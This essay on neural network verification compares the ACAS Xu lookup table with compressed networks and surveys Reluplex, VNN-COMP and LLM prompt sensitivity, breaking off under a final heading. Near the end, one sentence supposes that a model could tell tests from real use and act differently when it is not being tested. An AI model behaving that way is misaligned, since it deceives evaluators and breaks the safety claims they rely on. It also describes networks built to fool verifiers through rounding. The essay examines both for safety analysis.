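*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a collision avoidance system in both forms. The system has seven inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. It then chooses the advisory with the best score.

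The developers calculated the scores by dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each situation from the situations that could follow it. The table took hundreds of gigabytes. They removed grid points where the scores varied smoothly, which left 120 million points with five scores each. That still took more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 megabytes.

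They tried decision trees first. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table did at more than 6% of the grid points. A 2.4-megabyte neural network differed at only 2%, but took 50 times as long to run as the table. They therefore replaced that network with 45 small ReLU networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each has five inputs and six layers of 45 units, and only one runs at a time, so the networks are slightly faster than the table.

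*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes saving memory without a network by storing the table as a graph of yes-or-no tests, which would still be conventional software.

### Between the grid points

When an input falls between grid points, the table uses the scores of the nearest one. Suppose two neighbouring grid points differ only in distance, one at 1,000 feet and the other at 2,000. Inputs between them get the first point's scores below 1,500 feet and the second's above it. The scores jump at 1,500 feet, so the table has no useful Lipschitz constant, yet its output is completely predictable. Reading all 120 million entries gives the scores for every possible input, which takes two minutes at a million entries per second. Parnas said that engineers could trust discrete-state systems small enough to test exhaustively, and this table is small enough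 by modern standards.

The system as flown is a little harder to check because its sensors are imperfect. It averages each advisory's scores over several possible states, weighted by likelihood, so it can choose an advisory that isn't the best in any of them. Suppose two states are equally likely, and clear of conflict, weak left and strong left score 10, 8 and 0 in one and 0, 8 and 10 in the other. The averages are 5, 8 and 5, so the system chooses weak left. The same complication applies to the networks.

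Each network is continuous in its five inputs, but its outputs at the grid points don't determine its outputs between them. A tester could try all of a network's grid points, about 2.7 million, and still miss a fault. The strip of strong left turns that Sotoudeh and Thakur found between evenly spaced samples was in one of these networks.

The chosen advisory changes abruptly in both forms. In the table it can change only at the edge of a cell, and in a network it changes wherever the two best scores cross. The networks' scores can also jump when the system switches between the 45 networks. The table's scores include another jump, a penalty on "clear of conflict" that applies when the system is already advising a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet if both flew straight. Far from the intruder, the penalty lowers the score from about zero to −15 or below. It stops abruptly at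 the edge of the zone where it applies, and the networks fitted that edge badly. Julian and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula, so the finished system handles this jump in conventional code and uses a network for the smooth part of the task.

In simulation, the table had 1,472 near collisions per 10 million encounters and the first set of small networks had 1,846. Removing the penalty from the training data lowered the networks' count to 1,564, and a further adjustment to the training lowered it to 1,451. The final networks are about as safe as the table in these simulations, though they reverse the direction of a turn slightly more often. Julian and colleagues also show encounters in which a network avoids a near collision that the table doesn't, and they credit the network's smoother interpolation. So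 the networks may give better advice between grid points, even though the table's advice there is easier to predict.

### Checking a whole box of inputs

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a way to prove rules about every input in a box, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and close, the network never advises clear of conflict". Their program, also called Reluplex, searches the box for an input that breaks the rule. The rule is proved if the program establishes that there is none.

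Reluplex treats each unit's weighted sum and its output as separate unknowns. The network's weights give linear equations, and the box and the broken rule give limits on the unknowns. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can handle all of these, but not the requirement that each unit's two unknowns obey the ReLU formula. Fixing a unit as on or off makes its requirement linear, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex therefore lets units violate the formula temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for a unit that keeps violating it.

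Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The program checks whether the network's output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every unknown at zero. The final output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5. That unit's weighted sum is still zero, so the program raises it to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second unit's weighted sum becomes −0.5, so its output of zero is correct, and the program has found an answer without splitting.

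When x is between −1 and 1, the output cannot reach 1.5. The units' separate limits are too loose to show this, because each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, which would allow a total of 2. Splitting the range of x at zero gives a tighter limit. If x is at least zero, the second unit outputs zero and the total is x. If x is below zero, the first unit outputs zero and the total is −x. The total is therefore never more than 1.

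Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on a version of the collision-avoidance networks with 50 units per layer, or 300 per network. Splitting about 10% of the units into on and off cases often narrowed the limits on the other units' values enough to fix them all as on or off.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores better than a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
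| 2. Similar conditions: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
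| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

They judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table at that input.

Reluplex can also measure how far the inputs can move from a chosen point before the advisory changes. At three of five points, the advisory stayed the same when every input could change by up to 0.1. At the other two, it stayed the same for changes of up to 0.025 but could change when the limit was 0.05. A margin and a Lipschitz constant also give a safe distance, but it is usually smaller than the true one. Reluplex can narrow down the true distance as closely as the user likes.

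### Why some networks will always be hard to check

Katz and colleagues prove that checking such properties is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it, but finding that input can be as hard as solving any problem whose answers are easy to confirm.

Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that are each 0 or 1 and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of values meets every condition. A single ReLU unit can check a condition:

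y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding the results for n conditions gives n exactly when all of them hold. Deciding whether the network's output can reach n is therefore the same as solving the puzzle. The inputs could otherwise take any value from 0 to 1, so extra units force them to stay close to 0 or 1.

The same difficulty applies to conventional software, since a short program can check the same conditions. Programs with unbounded loops are harder still in principle, because no algorithm can answer such questions for all of them. The proof also doesn't mean that typical networks are hard to check. A 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved them all.

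### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A network can satisfy all these properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision. Properties 3 and 4, for example, require a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but the system issues a new advisory every second. If it advises a weak left turn and then a weak right, both advisories satisfy the properties, yet after two seconds the aircraft is back on its original heading and closer to the intruder. Each advisory changes the aircraft's position a second later, which changes the network's next input, so proving that the aircraft avoid each other requires a model of how they move.

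Bak and Tran used such a model in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They made the task easy for the system by assuming that sensors are perfect, that the aircraft immediately follows every advisory, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft started more than 60,760 feet apart and came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

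They searched backwards from the unsafe positions. For each small group of these, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory had been, for example, a strong left. They then ran the networks on those earlier positions and discarded any where the networks would not have advised a strong left. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier positions remain, the group is unreachable. If the search gets back to a valid starting position, it has found a route to a near collision.

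Bak and Tran rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that the number of network runs was finite. This in effect turned the networks back into tables. The method works regardless of a network's size and design, but a proof covers only the system with rounding. When the search found an unsafe route, they refined the grid until they also found collisions in the original system without rounding. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

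Bak and Tran's result shows that proofs about single outputs leave out what matters most here, which is whether the aircraft avoid a collision. A separate annual competition now covers systems in which a network controls a machine over time, and Sasaki (2026) describes it as complementary to the main competition, which tests single outputs. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table, so their result doesn't show that the networks are more dangerous than it. Both the table and the networks had near collisions in Julian and colleagues' simulations, which included sensor noise.

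### What verification programs can do now

The main competition is VNN-COMP, which had 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and 30 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). In 2026, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the regular part of the competition. Like Reluplex, it calculates limits for each unit and splits cases when these limits are too loose, but it does so for many cases at once on a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored almost as highly. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

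The collision-avoidance networks are now easy to verify. Three programs settled all 186 queries about the original ten properties, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding violations in 47, of which 39 concern property 2. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. Reluplex took nearly three hours per network on average for the other 41, whereas a program called PyRAT took under three seconds for each of the 45. Reluplex could not settle property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a violation in 0.37 seconds.

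The 2026 competition also included 50 queries about whether these networks are monotonic, and the programs found a violation for every query. Armstrong's method of testing only the corners of a box would therefore not have been valid in those cases.

Verification tools can check much larger networks when the questions are narrower. The largest in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in each collision-avoidance network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for VGGNet16, which covered changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. Other networks in the competition predicted the remaining life of aircraft parts, estimated power flows in an electricity grid or screened questions to a medical chatbot.

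A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's vision transformers have only about 70,000 weights, but α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties about them, even though each colour value could change by at most 1/255. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The organizers check a reported violation by running the network on the input, but they have no similar way to check a proof. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

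Most of the image queries cover only a small neighbourhood of one picture. The problems that cover a system's whole range of states, such as those in the cersyve set, have two to six inputs and use networks with a few thousand weights.

### Proofs about exact numbers

Most verification programs prove statements about a network by assuming its arithmetic is exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and that order can differ between machines.

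Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verification program they tested could be misled this way. They also argue that a guarantee covering the actual machine's arithmetic is much harder to compute. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for guarantees based on Lipschitz constants.

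Rounding can also affect the verification program. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error regularly and reset the calculation if it exceeded a millionth, but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. In VNN-COMP, a program can report an input as a violation when the organizers' software does not. The 2026 rules put differences of up to 0.0001 in a separate category and don't penalize them.

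Szász and colleagues designed their networks to magnify rounding errors, and a network's supplier could do the same. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly where two scores are nearly equal. The table is less exposed to rounding errors because looking up a score involves little arithmetic.

### How far the example extends

On this task, the lookup table is more predictable than the networks. Every score in the table can be read in two minutes, while checking the networks requires specialized programs whose proofs may not hold exactly on the aircraft's computer. But a table is an unusually simple kind of conventional software. A program with many branches and loops could be much harder to check than these networks, and it might have no finite list of cases.

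The table's advantage also depends on having few inputs. Ten more inputs with ten possible values each would increase the table from 120 million grid points to 1.2 × 10¹⁸, too many to store on an aircraft or check one by one. A network could accept the extra inputs with a modest increase in size, but checking it over their whole range would probably be impractical, and engineers would have to settle for proofs about small neighbourhoods around particular inputs.

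Collision avoidance is also unusual because people can specify the right answer. The table gives it at 120 million points, and rules such as "turn if the intruder is directly ahead" cover whole regions. No such table or rule exists for recognizing a pedestrian in a photograph, so verification usually shows only that the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. ACAS Xu is therefore a good guide to tasks with a few measured inputs and a clear specification, such as Zakrzewski's fuel gauges and the reactor alarm that Bishop and colleagues tested, but not to tasks that start from images.

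## Whether the argument applies to language models

Large language models are neural networks, but they may not share the predictability of ReLU networks. Their inputs are text, which doesn't vary gradually, and nearly all of them are transformers, which contain operations that a ReLU network doesn't have.

### Nothing lies between two prompts

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. No prompt lies halfway between "Delete the old files" and "Delete the new files". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and each is a separate point. As with the occupation codes in the loan example, continuity doesn't limit how much the output can change when one token replaces another.

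The model first looks up a vector for each token, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A tester could move gradually from the vector for "old" to the vector for "new" and watch the output change. But the vocabulary includes only 50,000 of the possible vectors, so almost every vector along the way matches no token, and no user could send it. These intermediate vectors are useful only for reasoning about real prompts. If the distance between two tokens' vectors, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant L, is less than the margin, swapping one token for the other can't cause a failure.

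Distance between prompts is also hard to define. "Do not delete the files" has one more token than "Do delete the files" but means the opposite. The extra token also shifts every later token by one place, so the prompts differ at almost every position. Under the distance that Chaudhuri and colleagues used for lists, the two prompts are infinitely far apart because their lengths differ.

Conventional programs that read text have the same problem, and it is often worse. A compiler can reject a whole program over one missing bracket, while a language model usually answers a question that contains a typo as if the typo weren't there. Continuity doesn't explain this tolerance, so researchers have to measure how far it extends.

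### Attention and normalization are curved

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which mixes information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step, which applies a small ordinary network to each token's vector. For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by fixed weights to get three new vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ, where pᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

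and d is the number of entries in a query. This is a weighted average, like the one Platt recommended in 1992, and the weights follow curves. With two tokens whose scores differ by s, the higher-scoring one has weight 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is the S-shaped curve from Armstrong's network.

Transformers also normalize each token's vector, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The division isn't linear, because the standard deviation depends on the input. The feed-forward step would be piecewise linear with ReLU, but most modern language models use smooth functions such as GELU or SwiGLU instead.

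A standard transformer is therefore continuous in its vectors but doesn't consist of linear regions. Designs that send each token to a few of many sub-networks can jump where that choice changes. Two tests can't share a linear formula, and ExactLine has no finite list of bends to find, so testers can't interpolate exactly between tests and have to rely on a bound on how steeply the output can change.

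*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) shows how to construct transformers that approximate any ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs, without a large increase in size. The result shows only that suitable weights exist, so it doesn't imply that trained transformers are piecewise linear. It is mostly bad news for testers, because the functions a transformer can approximate include Telgarsky's sawtooth and the ReLU version of Armstrong's dip.

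### Two piecewise-linear accounts

Two papers from 2026 nevertheless describe transformers in terms of flat pieces. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) use tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that replaces addition with taking the larger of two numbers. They divide the attention scores by a "temperature" and shrink the temperature towards zero, so that all the weight goes to the key with the highest score. If the keys are fixed, the space of possible queries splits into convex cells, one for each key that can score highest, and attention returns that key's value throughout the cell. For example, if queries are single numbers and the keys are 1 and −1, attention returns the first key's value for every positive query and the second key's value for every negative query.

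This function is flat except for a jump at zero, so it resembles the collision-avoidance table more than a ReLU network. To obtain a continuous piecewise-linear function, Su and Liu let the values change with temperature in a special way, which they acknowledge doesn't describe a standard transformer. They find that the maximum number of linear regions in such a model grows in proportion to N^(HL) for N tokens, H attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel) and L layers, provided that H is smaller than the number of entries in a token's vector. With two heads and three layers, making the prompt ten times as long makes the maximum a million times as large.

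Su and Liu's count applies when one token's vector varies and the keys stay fixed. In a real model the keys also depend on the prompt, so the boundaries between cells are curved. Su and Liu also leave out normalization, because it isn't piecewise linear. Their count is a maximum, and Hanin and Rolnick showed that for ordinary ReLU networks the maximum is a poor estimate of the actual number of regions.

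Su and Liu also bound how far ordinary attention is from the zero-temperature limit. If the winning score, after division by √d, leads all the others by at least δ, the output differs from the winner's value by at most

D × (N − 1) × e^(−δ),

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 10, this is 4.5% of D. With a lead of 5 it is 6.7 × D, which is useless because a weighted average can't be further than D from the winner's value anyway.

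Attention is often much less concentrated than this. Emadi (2026) tracked three models with 774 million parameters through early training in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*. The largest attention weight for each token rose on average from 0.010 to 0.174, so it was typically still far less than half of the total.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) gives the other account. Laguerre geometry divides a space into convex cells around weighted centres. One of the paper's results applies directly to real models. A model's last step scores every token in the vocabulary with a linear function of the final vector, so the final vectors that give a particular token the highest score form a convex cell. If two prompts lead to final vectors in the same cell, every vector on the line segment between those two vectors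 produces the same next token.

Ma and Wolfinger's theorem about the whole transformer covers only a prompt with a single token. A single token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, and attention reduces to multiplying by fixed matrices. The whole model is then piecewise linear if its activation function is piecewise linear and it has no normalization. For smooth activation functions, they substitute ReLU networks that closely approximate them on a chosen dataset. The approximation isn't guaranteed to hold outside that dataset, where a tester needs to predict the model's behavior.

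For longer prompts, they separate a token's attention to itself, which they treat as linear, from the contribution of the other tokens. They describe this contribution as a push that moves the token's vector from one linear region to another. The separation helps with their aim of interpreting a model's intermediate vectors. But the push depends on the curved attention weights, so the model's output is still not a piecewise-linear function of the prompt's vectors. A tester can't use either account to interpolate between two ordinary prompts.

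### Why attention has no overall Lipschitz constant

A curved function can still be predictable if its slope is limited. Every finite ReLU network has such a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has none when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The proof is easy to follow when each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. If the three tokens are 0, c and −c, the first token's score with every token is zero, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their average, which is 0. If c is 100 and the first token changes from 0 to 0.1, its scores become about 0, 10 and −10, nearly all the weight goes to the second token, and the output rises to almost 100. The slope of the output with respect to the first token, at zero, is the variance of the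 three tokens plus 1/3. This slope is 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100, and it grows without limit as the tokens spread out.

Attention has a finite constant if its inputs are bounded, and in practice they are. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model can receive only finitely many inputs, and normalization limits the size of the vectors that reach each attention step. In *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), Castin, Ablin and Peyré proved that for such inputs the constant, measured with Euclidean distance, grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. When they tested real text in two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, the slope grew roughly as the fourth root of n. At that rate, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would make attention about three times as steep. They also constructed inputs on which the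 slope grew as √n, so the same increase in length would make attention ten times as steep.

Emadi removes the dependence on length by measuring only the change in the most affected token, but the resulting bound can still be very large. For an attention step with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (12 heads of width 64 and token vectors with 768 entries), Emadi's formula gives a bound of 2,316 if all the weight matrices have norm 1 and the inputs have the standard size.

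Normalization also has a constant, which can be large because dividing by a tiny standard deviation greatly magnifies small changes. Software adds a small number, often 0.00001, under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification to about 316. Together the two steps give a bound of about 730,000 for the attention half of one layer. Multiplying the bounds for 12 layers gives more than 10⁷⁰. The true constant could be far smaller, as with the product of layer norms in a ReLU network, but a tester can't assume that it is.

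### What a small constant costs

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to train models with a small Lipschitz constant. After every training step they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit. They also removed normalization, divided attention scores by d instead of √d, and replaced the usual sum of a layer's input and output with a weighted average. The table shows results for models with 145 million weights trained on internet text.

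| Limit on weight norms | Certified bound on L | Next tokens predicted correctly | Tokens used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Keeping the bound at 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The model that matched the ordinary transformer needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless.

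Even a bound of 10 is of little use for comparing prompts. In that model, every token's vector has a size of at most 1. If two tokens have perpendicular vectors of size 1, swapping one for the other moves the input by about 1.4, so the bound allows the output scores to change by up to 14. The vector of output scores has a size of at most 8, so the scores can't change by more than 16 even without the bound.

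The largest bounds are probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no internal value in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160, while the largest in the ordinary transformer was 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues got a bound below 2 on an easier task, with a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. It predicted 60% of tokens correctly and fitted new text better than a standard baseline, though they warn that the baseline's designer may not have tuned it carefully.

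### From a near tie to a different text

Even if a model's scores change gradually, its text changes in whole tokens. In greedy decoding, the software picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. If "Yes" scores 12.01 and "No" scores 12.00, a relative shift of slightly more than 0.01 toward "No" reverses the choice, and the model then continues from a different text.

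Rounding errors can make a language model produce different text from the same prompt. These errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses this order according to the size of the calculation, which changes when it processes several requests together. The text can therefore depend on whether the prompt runs alone or in a batch.

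*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured the effect of changing the batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the first token changed in 2.1% of cases, and 25% of the pairs of runs had diverged by the twentieth token. If that rate of about 1.4% per token continued, about 94% of pairs would diverge by token 200. With 32-bit numbers, none of the 5,610 cases for each model diverged. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar contrast in a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. On a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its outputs diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format.

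Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on six models and three benchmarks. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The most important factor in whether a token changed was how close the two leading scores were. The rounding error built up over 22 layers didn't distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it didn't.

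*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) gives a condition under which two runs produce the same text. If no token's score differs by more than ε between the runs, and the top two scores are more than 2ε apart, both runs choose the same token. The next step then starts from the same text, so the same argument applies again. This is the margin rule for classifiers applied once per token, and the guarantee ends at the first token where the gap is 2ε or less.

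A language model's probabilities are more stable than the text it generates. Many services choose each token at random according to these probabilities, so a token whose probability falls from 50.1% to 49.9% is chosen almost as often as before. Suppose a disturbance changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most 0.0001, whatever the text so far. Over 1,000 tokens, it can change the probability that the text has any given property by at most 0.1. It is therefore easier to predict how often a model will do something than to predict its exact words.

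Two different texts can also lead to the same answer. Differences matter more in an agent, a system in which a language model takes a series of actions with software tools, because each action changes the next input, as in the collision-avoidance encounters. For example, an agent that deletes a file instead of moving it will see a different folder at its next step. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that a misread instruction can affect later actions in this way. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information agents received during office and software tasks, and found that they rarely questioned it and often passed it on.

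The damage from a misread instruction depends on how much freedom the task allows. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most agents recovered well from tool errors, but that their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied widely. A misreading had fewer ways to cause harm on a benchmark that permits only a narrow set of valid actions. This favours putting conventional software around a model, because a program that accepts only a few actions can limit the consequences of a change in wording.

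### How much wording and format matter

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurements in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied details of the prompt such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after labels like "Passage:", but kept the words the same. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and recorded the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions. These models are now old, and the measured differences depend heavily on how researchers score answers.

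Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this scoring with having the model write an answer and another language model judge whether it is correct. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with probability scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The models' ranking also became much more consistent. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring.

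That conclusion is convincing for average accuracy, but individual answers are less stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and incorrect under others. This happened for 14% of the science questions, even though Gemma-2's average accuracy on them barely changed. As in Lohn's experiment with blurred images, the average did not reflect changes in individual answers.

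*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which also used probability scoring, provides an even clearer case. It tested a model with a billion weights on a set of multiple-choice questions before and after rewording them. The model went from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149, yet its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. A tester who wants to rely on individual answers needs a stricter measure than accuracy, such as the one in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which counts a model as reliable on a question only if it answers every paraphrase correctly.

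Some recent results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models to choose what to protect in situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers detected no reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first when the 262 prompts were paraphrased. This result is also an average, but safety claims are often about such tendencies.

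Agents may be more sensitive. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared paraphrases and synonyms with equally severe changes in presentation, such as reordering, new formatting and added distractions. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agents' final answers more often, by 19 to 21 percentage points. The difference was 11 points without the Qwen models, so its size depends heavily on the choice of models.

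### Whether behaviour is smooth in meaning

A tester might still be able to interpolate if prompts with similar meanings led to similar behaviour. The tester would need a way to measure how close two meanings are. A common method uses a model to convert each sentence into a vector, then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows how cosine similarity can miss a change in meaning. In the study, 118 generated paraphrases of robot instructions were rejected because they changed the meaning or were too far from the original. A separate judge caught 115 of them and the cosine check only three. One rejected paraphrase told the robot to drop an object instead of placing it carefully, yet had a cosine of 0.93 with the original. Accepted paraphrases in one group averaged only 0.81,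 so an instruction with the wrong meaning scored higher than many with the right one.

A small distance doesn't guarantee the same answer either. *PSF-Med* (2026) collected 158 pairs of questions about chest X-rays that had a similarity above 0.95 but got opposite yes-or-no answers from the medical model MedGemma 4B. The researchers selected these pairs because the answer changed, so they don't show how often this happens. One internal feature that differed strongly within the pairs responded to formal clinical language, which suggests that the model was reacting partly to tone.

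Other evidence suggests that behaviour partly follows meaning. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared plain paraphrases with versions that also changed how a decision was framed. Adding value-laden narration changed the models' decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and changing the time period described did so 9 points more often. More vivid narration changed decisions no more often than paraphrasing did. Larger changes in content therefore tended to have larger effects across many prompts, but a guarantee would need a limit on the effect for every prompt.

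Safety testers often need to predict across much larger distances, from a test scenario to a situation that looks nothing like it. Suppose two models pass a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. Developers trained one directly on similar dilemmas and the other to advise people who face dilemmas of their own.

The two models could still behave very differently elsewhere. The first might have learned only how to respond to one kind of scenario, while the second might have learned reasons that apply in many situations. How far each model's good behaviour extends would then depend on what it had learned, which the test results alone don't show.

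The assumption that a model treats nearby inputs alike fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use, because it can then behave differently on two almost identical prompts when only one looks like a test.

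## When test results support a safety claim about untested inputs

A behavioural safety claim is a statement that a system will not act in some harmful way over a stated range of inputs, such as "in winds below 40 km/h, the drone never flies within ten metres of a person". Nobody can test every input in such a range, so how strongly passed tests support the claim depends on what else the tester knows about the system and its use.

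### Conditions for an interpolation claim

Under the basic guarantee, no input in a range fails if every test's margin is at least L × r. A tester needs everything in this table to use the guarantee in a safety argument.

| Condition | Evidence it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A distance between inputs that tracks what matters for the harm | An account of how the harm comes about | The guarantee holds but may cover the wrong inputs |
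| A certified bound on how fast the output changes | A proof from the weights, code or design | The claim depends on a guess about L |
| A margin at each test | The numerical output and the limit for failure | A pass covers only the tested input |
| Tests close enough to every input in the range | A calculation of the largest gap | The claim covers only the neighbourhoods of the tests |
| A way to detect inputs outside the range | A check that runs while the system is in use | Nobody knows when the claim applies |

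Euclidean distance between images is a poor guide to whether they call for the same action. Adding 0.05 to each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens the image and moves it a distance of 19.4, but a car should brake exactly as before. Painting over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which could hide a distant pedestrian, moves the image by at most 17.3. Any neighbourhood large enough to include the brighter copy therefore also includes images that call for a different action. A controller whose inputs are speeds and physical distances avoids this problem because known physics relates those quantities to the harm.

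Smaller margins require more tests. With three inputs, reducing one test's margin to a tenth reduces the volume it covers to a thousandth. Covering the lost volume could take up to 1,000 more tests if their margins are just as small.

A system with a few measured inputs can detect when they fall outside the range by comparing each one with its limits. Detection is much harder for images, because nearly every new photograph lies outside the convex hull of the old ones and classifiers can label random noise with high confidence. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists monitoring during operation among the usual requirements for critical systems with learned parts. The system also needs a safe response when the monitor raises an alarm. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep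 Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that switches to a simpler classifier, which engineers can verify, whenever the main one has low confidence. That design fails if the main classifier has high confidence on an input unlike any in its training data.

The system in use must also be the one the tester examined. Retraining changes the weights, so the tester has to recalculate the bound and the margins.

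### What 3,000 passed tests establish

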